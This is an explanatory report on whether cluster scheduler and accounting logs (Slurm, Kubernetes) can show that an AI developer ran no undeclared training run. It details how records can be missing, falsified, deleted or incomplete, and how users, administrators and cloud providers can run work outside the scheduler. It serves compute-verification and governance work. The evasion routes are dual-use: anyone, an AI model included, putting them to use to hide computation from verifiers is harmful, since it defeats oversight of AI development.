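# Job Scheduler and Accounting Logs as Evidence of Everything an AI Cluster Ran

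## What would job records have to show?

A job scheduler is a program that divides a computing cluster's machines among its users. Most schedulers can also record who ran each piece of work, or job, on which machines, when, and with what resources. Operators keep these job records for purposes such as billing and tracing faults. Developers train large AI models on clusters that use the same software, so the records are an obvious place for an outsider to check what a cluster ran, and in particular whether that included a large undeclared training run.

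People who run clusters tend to assume that the records are complete. In slides for a system administrators' course, Vogt describes the accounting database as holding the information of "all jobs that ran on the cluster". That is a fair working description, but a job is work that went through the scheduler, so the description does not tell us whether anything else ran.

### A training cluster and its parts

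*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster that a single project used to develop language models. It has 100 servers, called nodes, each with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators, for a total of 800. Accelerators are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. A fast network joins the nodes so that hundreds of accelerators can work on one model, and shared storage holds the data and the saved copies of the model. Users log in to separate front-end nodes. The scheduler is Slurm, a widely used open-source program.

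According to the overview by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, a central controller keeps the queue of waiting jobs and assigns nodes to them. A small program on each node waits for work, runs it and reports back. A job is an allocation of resources to a user for a set time. An accounting database can store the job history, but it is optional. Users can start, cancel and list jobs. Administrators can also change the cluster's configuration and manage the database, so the same people may control both the machines and the record of what the machines did.

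The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats this number as a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is also why some legal thresholds use it. Konishi and colleagues sized their cluster for further training of a model with 70 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

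6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Suppose each accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is realistic for an H100 in well-tuned training. The run then needs about 87,500 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. That is less than five days of the whole cluster's time, or about 1.2% of its annual chip-hours. A log that accounted for 98% of the year's chip-hours could still omit the entire run.

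### Two different claims

A verifier is the outside party that tests an operator's claims. The operator might want to prove to the verifier that a run took place as described, or that no other run took place.

A single job record can support the positive claim. It gives a user, a set of nodes, and a start and end time, and the verifier can compare these with the code, the saved copies of the model and the people involved. The rest of the log could be missing and it would make no difference. (In practice a long run may leave more than one entry. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's clusters, puts the mean time to failure of a job on 1,024 accelerators at 7.9 hours, so a month-long run of that size would break off some ninety times. But the operator knows which entries belong to it and can produce them.)

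To show that a cluster did not run something, an operator must produce every job record and show that nothing ran without one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, take the same approach, using signed "receipts" from a secure processor beside each chip. The receipts for one workload are enough to show how much computation went into one model. To show what the chips did not do, the operator has to combine the receipts for all workloads and show that they use up the data centre's capacity, a method known as compute accounting. Other ways to support a negative claim hardly depend on logs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,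 suggest limiting the network links between small groups of chips, so that no group could usefully join a large training run, whatever its records contain.

Financial auditors have long distinguished between these two claims. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard set by the US regulator of public company auditors (PCAOB), separates "occurrence" (the recorded transactions happened) from "completeness" (all the transactions that should be in the accounts are there). It also separates tests for overstatement from tests for understatement, because a test designed for one may be useless for the other.

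Job records would have to be complete, as well as accurate. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if a fraction *p* of records is false, *k* random checks will hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 0.1%, 3,200 checks give about 96%, however long the list is. But random checks can't find a workload that has no record. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem because their list comes from devices on the cables in and out of the data centre. A verifier who samples from the operator's own job log doesn't have that protection.

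The number of records is also a poor measure of how complete a log is. In the Meta clusters, more than 40% of training jobs used a single accelerator, but jobs on 256 or more took over 66% of accelerator time in one cluster and over 52% in the other. Konishi and colleagues found the same pattern on their smaller system. An operator could therefore hand over 99.9% of its job records and still leave out a large share of the computation.

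Nuclear inspectors have had to deal with the same distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991. In 1995 its Board reaffirmed that inspections should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare, according to a booklet from the US Department of Energy (2021). Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had given the agency its fuller set of access rights in 2024. The agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, but for 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. The IAEA bases its assurance of completeness on its ability to detect undeclared material and activities.

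### Four conditions

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same requirement to AI operators, whose declarations must be correct and complete. Job records can support the negative claim on their own only if four conditions hold.

1. Every workload creates a record.
2. The record describes the workload truthfully.
3. The record survives unchanged until the verifier reads it.
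4. The records cover every accelerator the operator has.

Together these are enough. Suppose they all hold and a forbidden run took place. It used some of the operator's accelerators, and the records cover those. It created records, the records described it truthfully, and they are still there. So a verifier who reads everything, and adds up runs that someone split into several jobs, will find it. If the verifier finds nothing, there was nothing on those machines. (A developer that also rents accelerators elsewhere would need the same from its landlord.)

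Any one of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a cluster has ten nodes with eight accelerators each. Its operator claims that no large training run took place in June and hands over the month's job records. In fact, someone trained a model on six of the nodes for two weeks, using 16,128 chip-hours, or 28% of the cluster's capacity for the month.

The run may have no record. If an administrator logs in to the six nodes directly during a fortnight when nobody else needs them and starts the training by hand, the scheduler receives no request and writes no entry. This can happen even if every entry in the log is true, nobody edits the log, and the scheduler manages all ten nodes.

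The team could also falsify the record by submitting the run through the scheduler under the name "customer-inference" (inference is running a finished model to answer requests). The nodes and times would be right, and only the purpose would be wrong. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a larger version of this case, in which a developer declares 80% of its computation as inference and 20% as training while the whole facility works on one training run. An operator may not need to falsify the log at all, because the log may not show what a job was for. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to choose hardware for running language models, drew on 500,000 jobs from a Slurm database and could identify only 903 that looked like vLLM, a common program for serving models. The database held utilisation and exit status, but not which model ran. (The job scripts might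 have revealed more, but the researchers did not read them, for privacy reasons.) Where records contain this little, the operator has to describe the workload afterwards, and the verifier has to check that description as well.

In another version, the scheduler accurately records the job as "pretrain-large", but on 1 July an administrator deletes the entry from the database before exporting the file. The verifier then receives the same file as in the case where the administrator started the run by hand. An honest operator would also have handed over this file if the six nodes had stood idle.

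Finally, the records may not cover all the hardware. Suppose an operator runs two schedulers, one over four nodes and the other over six, and both keep complete and accurate logs. If the verifier receives only the first log, it will believe the operator has four nodes. Checking that log more carefully won't reveal the other six, because a scheduler has no entries for machines outside its configuration. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters as a separate verification problem, Cankaya and colleagues leave them out of their design, and Shavit proposes tracking chips through the supply chain so that owners cannot understate how many they have. Such gaps are also common for innocent reasons. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational report on training a language model, has 60 nodes for training and three spares. A record of the main job would leave the 24 accelerators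 in the spare nodes unexplained.

In each of these four cases, the verifier ends up with a log that an honest operator could have produced, so the log alone is not enough to tell whether the operator was honest.

### Why the same log can be worth more or less

A log that shows no forbidden run is evidence that none took place only to the extent that such a run would probably have changed the log. That depends on who might want to hide a run and what they control.

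An honest operator wants an accurate log because it uses the log for billing and repairs. Records still go missing when databases crash or engineers test a repaired node by hand. Slurm partly guards against this. Vogt notes that its controller stores new accounting entries itself while the database service is down. Accidental gaps are unrelated to what the missing jobs did, and an accident is unlikely to leave two weeks of records missing on six nodes. The PCAOB's standard treats a company's own information as more reliable when its controls over that information work, and calls for auditors to test either the information or the controls. That approach seems about right for an operator known to be honest.

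Even if the operator is honest, a dishonest employee may want to train a private model on company hardware. The log's value as evidence then depends on the employee's access rights. An ordinary user can give a job a false name but, in a well-configured system, cannot delete its accounting entry. An administrator may be able to do both, and to start work outside the scheduler. Even so, an administrator would struggle to acquire six extra nodes unnoticed, or to occupy six out of ten nodes for two weeks without colleagues asking why their jobs are waiting. The operator can also help the verifier by keeping a copy of the log where the administrator cannot reach it and having someone else compare it with the original.

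An operator that wants to deceive the verifier is much harder to deal with, because it employs the administrators, exports the file and decides which buildings a visitor sees. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator will try to produce a log that shows no violations. The problem is worst between countries. A government can fine a domestic company and require it to keep records, but Scher and Thiergart assume that states with ample resources would be the ones trying to evade an international agreement.

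We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much the three situations differ. Suppose the log is always clean if there was no hidden run, and the verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that one took place.

| Situation | Chance of a clean log despite a hidden run | Suspicion after seeing a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| Honest operator | 2% | 0.2% |
| Honest operator, dishonest employee | 50% | 5% |
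| Deceiving operator | 99% | 9.9% |

The right-hand column follows from Bayes' rule, but the middle column is guesswork, and the starting suspicion would surely differ between the situations too. Even so, the log in the bottom row barely changes the suspicion, and a longer or more detailed log from the same source would change it little more. Under the PCAOB's standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

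Deception also changes how the four conditions combine. Without it, if each held independently with 95% probability, all four would hold about 81% of the time, and improving any of them would help. But Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat will exploit the weakest part of a verification scheme, so the scheme's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part (they add that small violations in several places could be an exception). If the verifier would catch a false, deleted or missing record 95% of the time but an undeclared room of nodes only 20% of the time, an operator that means to cheat has about a 20% chance of being caught, and protecting the log better would not change that.

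Job records are of some use even when the operator is deceptive, because they commit it to a detailed account that other evidence can contradict. For example, North Korea gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and at first co-operated well, but the agency's own inspection data then failed to match the report. The IAEA could tell from the mismatch that something was wrong, although it could not determine what was missing or whether the report was complete.

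## What does a scheduler write down?

In the ten-node example, a team trained a model on six nodes for two weeks, and the operator's log concealed the run. Suppose instead that the team has nothing to hide. It submits the run to Slurm under its real name, and nobody alters the log afterwards. The resulting record is about as good as Slurm normally produces, but it still contains fairly little detail.

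### One job through Slurm

Chen, a member of the team, logs in to a front-end node and submits a script. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* explains that the submission command sends the central controller Chen's numeric user ID and a request for a number of nodes and a length of time. The site's plugins can change the request at this point. The controller checks that Chen is allowed to make the request, gives it a job number, and either queues it or reserves six nodes immediately. The job is this reservation of nodes, made before any program runs.

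Slurm's node program then starts Chen's script on the first of the six nodes. The script has to start the training program on all six, normally with a command called srun. Each launch inside an allocation is a job step. The controller sends the srun command a digitally signed credential that lists the resources the step may use. The command passes the credential and the program's name to the first node, which checks the signature and forwards the request to the other five. On each node, a helper process switches to Chen's user ID and starts the program. The controller takes no direct part in this last stage, which keeps its load down. Its approval covers only the use of resources, whatever the program is.

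When the training program ends, srun reports this to the controller. When the script ends, the node programs clear any leftover processes and the controller frees the nodes. The controller also sends the accounting database one message when the job starts and another when it completes. By default, the controller drops a finished job from its own list about five minutes after the job ends, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual page for Slurm's main configuration file. After that, anyone who wants the job's history has to look in the database.

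The database holds several rows for one job, listed in NVIDIA's introduction for Slurm users. If Chen's job is number 48213, row 48213 describes the whole allocation, 48213.batch the script, and 48213.0 the first program that srun launched. There may also be a row called 48213.extern for processes that reached the job's nodes by another route, such as a direct login. This row depends on an optional setting, according to *Step Management*, a set of SchedMD training slides.

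The main row might look like this. The entries are invented, but the fields come from SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that prints job records.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | Controller | Which request this was |
| User | chen | System, from the login that sent the request | Whose login it was, though not who was typing |
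| Account | language | User, from the accounts open to that user | Whose budget paid |
| JobName | pretrain-large | User | Nothing by itself |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=6 --gres=gpu:8 train.sh | User typed it, system copied it | What the user asked for, and the script's file name |
| Submit, Start, End | 8 June 09:12, 8 June 09:14, 22 June 09:14 | System clock | When the job held the nodes |
| NodeList | node01 to node06 | Controller | Which nodes it held |
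| AllocTRES | node=6, gres/gpu=48 | Controller | How many accelerators it held |
| State, ExitCode | COMPLETED, 0:0 | System, but the script sets its own exit code | That the script ended and reported no error |

A verifier can work out from the times and the accelerator count that the job held 48 × 336 = 16,128 chip-hours. An ordinary user can't falsify those fields, though an administrator might, so they are good evidence of how much hardware the job tied up. They don't show whether the accelerators were busy. The fields that bear on the job's purpose are poor evidence of what the hardware was doing, because they mostly come from the user and Slurm doesn't check them.

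The batch script would help, since it contains the commands the job was meant to run. Slurm can store a copy of every script and its environment variables, but only if the site turns this on. Even a stored script may not reveal much. Chen's could be one line that runs another file on the shared storage, and Slurm does not copy that file.

The accelerator count also depends on the site's settings. By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory, nodes and a few other resources, but not accelerators. Unless administrators had added them, Chen's row would show six nodes and no accelerators. A verifier who knows that the job had the nodes to itself can multiply by eight, but where jobs share nodes, the row doesn't show how many accelerators each job had. On clusters with several kinds of accelerator, the recorded type can also be wrong. SchedMD warns that this can happen when a site tracks only named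 types and a job requests accelerators without specifying a type. The error would carry over into any estimate of FLOP, because a new accelerator can do several times as much computation per hour as an old one.

A site may also have no job records at all. Slurm keeps no accounting data unless someone sets the option for where to store it. Another option, "nojobs", lets a site enforce limits on its users without storing anything about their jobs. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* suggests it for sites that want limits but don't much care about utilisation.

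### The same job in Kubernetes

Many AI developers manage some or all of their machines with Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google engineers first built for running online services. It runs programs in containers, which package a program with the software it needs. The smallest unit it schedules is a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together on one node.

For the same training run, Chen would write a description of the job (six pods, a container image, eight accelerators per pod) and send it to the API server, which receives almost all instructions to the cluster. The API server checks who sent the request and whether they have permission, then stores the description in the cluster's database. A controller uses the description to create an entry for each of the six pods. The scheduler chooses a node for each pod and writes the choice into that pod's entry. On each node,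 an agent called the kubelet starts the containers for the pods assigned to that node and reports the pods' state to the API server.

A pod's entry contains much of what a Slurm row does, and it also names the container image. The image name can be better evidence of purpose than a job name, especially if it includes a cryptographic hash, because anyone with access to the image store can move an ordinary label to different software. But these entries describe only the cluster's current state. If Chen deletes the job, its entry and its pods are normally deleted too, and Kubernetes has no built-in counterpart to Slurm's accounting database.

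Any history is in separate logs. Events are short notices, such as that the scheduler assigned a pod to a node or that a container started. The audit log is more useful to a verifier. It lists requests to the API server, with the sender, time, requested action and target object of each. The creation of the job, the choice of nodes and the kubelets' reports all pass through the API server, so a full audit log would let someone reconstruct most of the job's history.

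An administrator has to turn on the audit log by supplying a policy, which sets how much each entry contains. At the "Metadata" level, the log would show that Chen created a job called pretrain-large on 8 June, but would omit the request body, which holds the image and the number of accelerators. A policy can also include the body or skip whole classes of request.

### What the defaults keep

These are the defaults in the standard open-source versions. Cloud companies that run Kubernetes for their customers often choose their own.

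| Record | Default | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records | Off; once on, kept indefinitely | A purge setting |
| Slurm job scripts | Off | A purge setting |
| Kubernetes audit log | Off | Limits on the age and number of log files |
| Kubernetes events | Kept for one hour | Automatic expiry |
| Finished Kubernetes jobs | Kept until someone deletes them | Deletion by a user, or an optional timer |
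| Program output in Kubernetes | Up to five files of 10 MiB per container | Rotation, or deletion of the pod |

A verifier who arrived on 1 July would find no events from a job that ended on 22 June. The audit log might not reach back that far either, because of log rotation. When a log file reaches its size limit, the software starts a new one, and when there are too many old files, it deletes the oldest. The remaining files cover less time on a busier cluster. Kubelets and controllers constantly send requests to the API server, so routine entries can fill the log and cause the few entries about a two-week training run to be deleted. Operators who want to keep older logs copy them to separate storage before this happens, and a verifier would need to know whether the cluster's operator did so.

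Slurm keeps job records longer once accounting is on. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual page for the database service, it keeps them indefinitely unless the site sets a limit. Sites do set limits, because the databases grow. In a mailing-list exchange, *SlurmDB Archive settings?*, Edmon (2022) posted the settings of a Harvard cluster that purges every kind of record after six months and archives it to files. Archiving is a separate setting and is off by default, so a site that sets only the purge limit deletes its old records outright. If a site turns on archiving without choosing a directory, the files go to /tmp, a folder for temporary files that many Linux systems clear automatically.

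Some information about a job can survive a purge. Slurm also keeps running totals of usage for each user and account, which have their own purge limit. If the site tracks accelerators, these totals could still show that the "language" account used 16,128 chip-hours in June, long after the row for job 48213 was purged.

Slurm 26.05 lets a site delete stored job scripts while keeping the job records. Nielsen (2026), in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, explains that scripts used to accumulate without limit and could slow the database, particularly during upgrades. Nielsen recommends starting with a limit of 2,000 days and lowering it gradually. This is sensible maintenance, but a site short of space may first delete the scripts, which are the best evidence in the record of what a job did.

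### Many experiments in one job

One allocation can contain a lot of separate work. SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions jobs that launch thousands of steps, with Slurm acting as a second-level scheduler inside the job. Slurm can record each step, but a site can limit how many it stores or turn step records off.

Slurm has no such record if the user runs another scheduler inside the job. Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python programs across many machines, is a common choice in AI work. Chen could ask Slurm for six nodes for two weeks, start Ray on all of them with a single srun command, and then send every experiment to Ray. Ray would decide which of the 48 accelerators each experiment gets. Slurm's database would show one job with one numbered step. The row would look the same whether Ray had run two thousand small experiments or one training run that used all 48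 accelerators for thirteen days.

Kubernetes records have the same gap. The pods that host Ray can stay up for months under one image name while hundreds of experiments run in them. Even without Ray, a user can reserve nodes and work on them interactively. Slurm then records that a command shell ran, but not what the user typed into it.

Ray keeps its own list of tasks, but by default it holds the list in the memory of its main process, so the list disappears when the allocation ends unless someone has exported it. Ray's list is also easier to tamper with than Slurm's database, which belongs to the administrators. In this example, Ray runs under Chen's user ID, so Chen can change its settings or delete its files.

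Still, nesting conceals what ran and not how much hardware it had. If each accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, Chen's whole allocation comes to

16,128 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP needed for the 70-billion-parameter run described earlier, so this job could not have contained that run. A verifier looking for runs above some threshold could add up related allocations, set aside the small totals and ask for the inner records of the large ones.

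### Records lost by accident

An honest operator can lose a record at several points between the controller and the page the verifier reads. The controller saves its state to disk every five seconds by default, and a crash just before a save can erase just-submitted jobs, though this hardly matters for a two-week run.

The link to the database is a bigger weakness. During a database outage, the controller holds accounting messages in a queue, and Slurm can start to drop messages once the queue is full. Senator (2018), in *Tunable to set behavior when dbd.msgs is at capacity*, reported this from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a summer project was testing how Slurm fails. At the time, the queue had room for twice the maximum number of jobs plus four times the number of nodes. With a maximum of 10,000 jobs and 100 nodes, that is 20,400 messages. A cluster that runs a few large jobs would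 take a long time to fill the queue, but a shared cluster with thousands of short jobs could fill it quickly, and the lost messages might include the one recording the end of a large job.

About two weeks after the first report, the problem seemed to have reached a secure production cluster at the laboratory. Jobs there had wrong or unknown end times, which caused errors in its accounting and oversight reports. Senator argued that losing records at a site like this could be worse than not running jobs, and asked for a setting to make Slurm refuse new work instead. In version 20.02, SchedMD added an option that shuts the controller down when the queue is full. A verifier could usefully ask whether an operator has enabled it.

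If the message that a job has ended never arrives, the database keeps listing the job as running. Administrators call these runaway jobs. Until the record is repaired, the job appears to have used far more chip-hours than it did. Slurm has a command to repair these records, but it can't recover the true end time, so it uses the time the job was submitted, became eligible to run, or started, whichever is latest. For a job that actually ran, that is normally the start time. Chen's job would still be listed by name, but its recorded length would fall from two weeks to zero and its 16,128 chip-hours would be missing from the total.

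The database also holds records that may not appear in an export. By default, the sacct command lists only jobs since midnight, on one cluster, and shows ordinary users only their own. If Slurm has restarted a job under the same number, sacct lists only the latest attempt, which could leave out most of a long training run. The month-long run on 1,024 accelerators mentioned earlier, with its ninety or so interruptions, used about 737,000 chip-hours. If Slurm restarted it under the same number after every failure, the default listing would show only the last attempt, which might be 8,000 chip-hours, or about 1% of the run. An extra option lists the earlier attempts too, so a verifier who receives an export should also ask for the exact command that produced it.

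Sometimes a listing omits jobs and nobody knows why. Abele, an administrator at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, wrote to the Slurm mailing list about running jobs that were missing from the full listing, even when an administrator requested all users and a longer period. Searching for one of these jobs by its number found it. Its main row listed it as pending with no processors, but the rows for its steps listed them as running, and the live queue showed the job running on a node.

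The database service had crashed before the trouble began, which Abele thought was "possibly related". According to SchedMD, the ordinary listing omits jobs with no recorded eligibility time, but a search by job number includes them, so a half-written record might be missing from the listing and still turn up in a search. Nobody replied in the thread, and Abele's report does not establish the cause. Abele could find the missing job because the live queue still showed its number. A verifier who received only the full listing a month later would not have known which number to search for.

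## Who can run work without a job record?

A program that someone starts without the scheduler never gets a job number, unlike Abele's missing job, which went through Slurm.

This is possible because a node is an ordinary Linux server, and Slurm's node program is one of many programs running on it. A training program reaches an accelerator through the operating system and the manufacturer's driver, which check whether the program has permission to use the device but not whether the program belongs to a job. Slurm records only its own allocations and doesn't search the nodes for programs started some other way. If Chen starts training on node01 without Slurm, the accelerators will run just as fast, and Slurm will still list node01 as idle.

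The completeness of the log therefore depends on who can reach the accelerators without going through the scheduler. An ordinary user may be able to log in to a node directly. Administrators may control the nodes' operating system, the scheduler, or the machines that both run on. At a small site, one person may have all of this access.

### Ordinary users

On some clusters, anyone with an account can log in to the nodes directly over SSH, the standard Linux program for remote logins. If Chen does this and starts a program, the accounting database will have no row for it. But the node's login log will probably show Chen's name and the time, and any files the program saves will belong to Chen. Chen also can't stop Slurm from sending other people's jobs to the node, which appears idle. The two programs would compete for the same accelerators, and the other job's owner would probably complain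 when it slowed down or crashed.

SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a login check that closes most of this gap. When Chen tries to log in to node01, the check refuses the login unless Chen has a job running there. If Chen has one, the check attaches the session to that job's .extern row, so that Slurm can account for whatever Chen starts and clean it up when the job ends. If Chen has several jobs on the node, the check tries to identify the one the connection came from. When that fails, it normally picks the newest, so it may credit the work to the wrong job. OAR, another scheduler, has a similar check.

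None of this works until an administrator sets it up. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI clusters, turns on some of the necessary settings by default in its version of Slurm and leaves the rest to the cluster's administrator. The check normally covers only SSH, and SchedMD warns that multi-factor authentication may prevent it from attaching a session to a job. For sites that keep Slurm's files on shared storage, SchedMD suggests a setting that prevents a storage failure from locking people out of the nodes, but anyone who logs in during such a failure presumably does so without the check.

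Administrators can also remove the check and later restore it. BSC's *Revert "Remove pam_slurm_adopt from fox"*, a change to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's configuration files, restored the check on a machine called fox after an earlier change had removed it. A verifier who inspected fox afterwards would have found the check in place. Only the configuration history shows the gap, so a verifier should ask for that history as well as the current settings.

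The login check determines who can log in, but not which accelerators they can use once logged in. Suppose Chen submits six jobs, each for one accelerator on a different node, and they run for two weeks. The records would show 6 × 336 = 2,016 chip-hours. If nothing confines Chen's programs to the allocated accelerators, they could use all eight on each node, or 16,128 chip-hours in total. The records would then cover only an eighth of the computation, even though they were accurate.

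Linux can prevent this with control groups, which limit a set of processes to particular processors, memory and devices. A site can configure Slurm to use them to block each job from accelerators outside its allocation. Massimo (2025), in a question to the Slurm mailing list titled *pam_slurm_adopt and multiple jobs on the same worker node*, describes the same kind of limit on direct logins, where the session gets only the resources of the user's latest job on that node. A stricter site could also deny the accelerators to any process outside a job. With these limits and the login check, an ordinary user would need a software flaw or somebody else's password to do much work without a record.

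### Administrators of a node

According to SchedMD, the login check always admits root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, before it reads Slurm's configuration. A site can exempt other administrators too. In one arrangement, administrators can log in without a job, but if they have one on the node, their login is attached to it. In another, administrators skip the check entirely, so the work they do in that login goes unrecorded even if they have a job on the node.

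Limits on devices don't stop root either, because root can change them. An administrator can start a program on all eight of a node's accelerators, and the scheduler will have no record of what ran, who started it or when. Root can also edit the node's login log. The evidence most likely to survive is whatever the node has already sent elsewhere, such as a copy of the login log on a server that the administrator can't change. The run may also leave traces in the cluster's shared storage, network equipment and power readings.

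Kubernetes has similar gaps. Its security documentation explains that the kubelet, the agent on each node, can start pods from files on the node. The API server doesn't manage these pods. The kubelet normally creates an entry that makes them visible to the rest of the cluster, but sometimes the entry never appears, and then only tools on the node can find the pod. Someone with access to the container runtime, the program that starts containers, can launch one without the kubelet.

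Someone with direct access to the kubelet can run commands inside existing containers without creating entries in the audit log. The pod's record still has the right node and image name, but the accelerators may be doing something else. This doesn't always take an administrator, because the kubelet accepts anonymous requests by default, although Kubernetes notes that most providers change this.

Kubernetes recommends restricting access to the nodes, especially for superusers, and centrally reporting all access to the places where the kubelet looks for local pods. Central reporting is particularly useful to a verifier because the settings on a node can't fully constrain someone who can change them all. The evidence has to leave the node before that person can alter it.

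### Administrators of the scheduler

If a node administrator runs something in secret, the scheduler may send a job to the same node at any moment. The scheduler's administrator can prevent that by reserving nodes or marking them as under repair, without logging in to them.

In the ten-node cluster, one person could mark six nodes as faulty for a fortnight while another trained a model on them. The job log would have no entry for the run. But Slurm's database also stores the periods when nodes were unavailable, along with the reason an administrator gave, so the operator would now have to explain why six nodes needed two weeks of repairs. A verifier could ask for the fault reports and the invoices for parts. (Whether such hours are large enough to matter is a question about the cluster's total capacity.)

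Scheduler administrators can also turn off job accounting or edit the accounting database. They control the key used to sign the credentials that Slurm's nodes check before starting a program. The signature protects the nodes from requests forged by users, but administrators can use the key to sign a credential for any request.

The equivalent power in Kubernetes is access to etcd, the database that holds the cluster's current state. According to the Kubernetes documentation, someone who can write to etcd directly can create workloads without the request appearing in the audit log. Even a certificate issued only for checking etcd's health typically lets its holder read and change everything in the database. The kubelet on the chosen node would still report the new pod's state through the API server, so a detailed audit log could contain reports about a pod with no recorded creation request.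 A verifier could search for such pods.

The main control is to have different people administer the scheduler and the nodes. If the people who run the scheduler can't log in to the nodes as root, and the node administrators can't withdraw nodes from the scheduler, a long hidden run on busy machines needs at least two people. This separation is easier at a company with hundreds of engineers than at a university with three.

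### People who control the machines underneath

Whoever installs the operating system on each node and assigns nodes to clusters can also run work without a job record. On a rented cluster, this is usually the cloud company. Someone with this control can, for example, remove six nodes from the cluster, restart them under a different operating system and train a model there. Slurm would list the nodes as down or not list them at all. The old operating system's logs would also stop, since the new one keeps its own.

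If the nodes later return, Slurm may mark them as down with the reason "Node unexpectedly rebooted", a message that SchedMD covers in its list of common questions from administrators. Otherwise, the evidence would have to come from the system that installs the machines, the network switches, the power supply or the operator's inventory.

Nodes also join and leave a cluster for ordinary reasons. CoreWeave says that its software monitors every node and automatically replaces unhealthy ones. A name such as node03 might therefore refer to two different machines in the same month, while the first machine sits in a repair pool outside Slurm. Because the cluster's job records don't cover work on machines outside it, a verifier would need to track each machine by serial number and know at all times whether it was in the cluster, under repair, in storage or in another cluster.

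A verifier is better off when a separate company controls the machines, because a developer that rents its cluster could make nodes disappear in this way only if the cloud company helped or failed to notice. A developer that owns its data centre has every kind of access described here.

### The CSIRO case

In 2018, a contractor at Australia's national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), used its supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by running large numbers of calculations. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), the agency hired him that January to work on data archiving and software support, which gave him access to its servers and supercomputers. He changed data on them without authorisation to mine the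 cryptocurrency, and made about A$9,400.

CSIRO noticed a serious impairment of its systems and reported it to the police, who searched the man's home in March 2018. The police put the cost to the agency at A$76,000 or more, about eight times what he had earned. He pleaded guilty in February 2020 to unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment. That September, the court gave him a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

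The police accounts of this case don't establish that he evaded a scheduler. In *Government employee charged with using government IT systems to mine for cryptocurrency*, the Australian Federal Police alleged that he had manipulated programs to use the agency's processing power. They don't mention job records there or in their later statement on the sentence. The mining could have run outside the scheduler, or inside jobs whose records looked normal. We also don't know whether anyone checked the job records after the impairment was discovered.

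The case shows that a new contractor in a support role could have enough access to misuse a supercomputer. CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers*, which relays a newspaper's report, dates the mining to January and February 2018, so he must have started within weeks of arriving. The police report the mining's effect on the machines as the sign of trouble. Such effects may be common in the cases we hear about, because a miner who used only idle nodes would be less likely to disturb anyone and make the news.

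Measured by its money value, the computation was small by the standards of AI training. CoinDesk converts the agency's loss to about US$56,000, which would rent roughly 28,000 chip-hours today at an assumed price of US$2 per chip-hour. This is more than the hidden run in the ten-node example, but only about a third of the 87,500 chip-hours that the 70-billion-parameter run would need. CSIRO was also an honest operator that had every reason to find the culprit and went to the police immediately, so the case is weak evidence of how well an outsider would do against an operator that was itself hiding the work.

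### Why operators can't ban such access

An operator that forbade all work outside the scheduler would soon have to make exceptions for repairs and debugging. If Slurm's node program has crashed, an engineer can't use Slurm to repair it. If a training job freezes, somebody may need to log in to several nodes to find the stuck process. The login check can attach an ordinary user's debugging session to the frozen job, but it often won't attach the session of an engineer who needs root.

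New machines also need a burn-in test, which runs them at full load so that weak parts fail before users depend on them. The scheduler may not list the machines yet during this test. CoreWeave says it tests every node when the node enters service and throughout its life, and that its staff look for faults as subtle as an accelerator getting simple sums slightly wrong.

Burn-in tests are meant to keep the accelerators busy, so a verifier may have trouble telling them from training by power readings. Suppose each node is tested for 48 hours. The ten-node cluster would use 80 × 48 = 3,840 chip-hours, less than a quarter of what the hidden run needed. An operator that claimed to be testing six nodes for two weeks would be reporting a test seven times the normal length. But a new cluster with 10,000 accelerators would use 480,000 chip-hours in the same 48-hour test, more than five times what the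 70-billion-parameter run needed. The operator could cut the tests to a day and have more than enough chip-hours left for that run.

Work that would otherwise leave no job record still needs to be recorded. Administrators can submit some of it as ordinary jobs, such as tests on nodes already in Slurm. For the rest, someone should create an entry before the work starts, naming the engineer and the approver and listing the machines' serial numbers, the reason, the program and the expected finishing time. The operator should store these entries where the engineer can't change them.

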